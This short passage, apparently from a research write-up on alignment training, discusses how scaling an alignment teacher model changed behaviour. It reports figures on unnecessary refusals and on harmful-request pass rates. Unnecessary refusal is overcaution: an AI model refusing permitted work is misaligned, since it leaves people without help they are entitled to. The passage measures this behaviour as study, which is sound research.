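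Any of these results might change with model size. When Reflection increased its alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same data and recipe, unnecessary refusals fell by 49%, while its pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3%. A small base model would make the four-arm experiment affordable, but the balance between pretraining and value training could differ in a large one.
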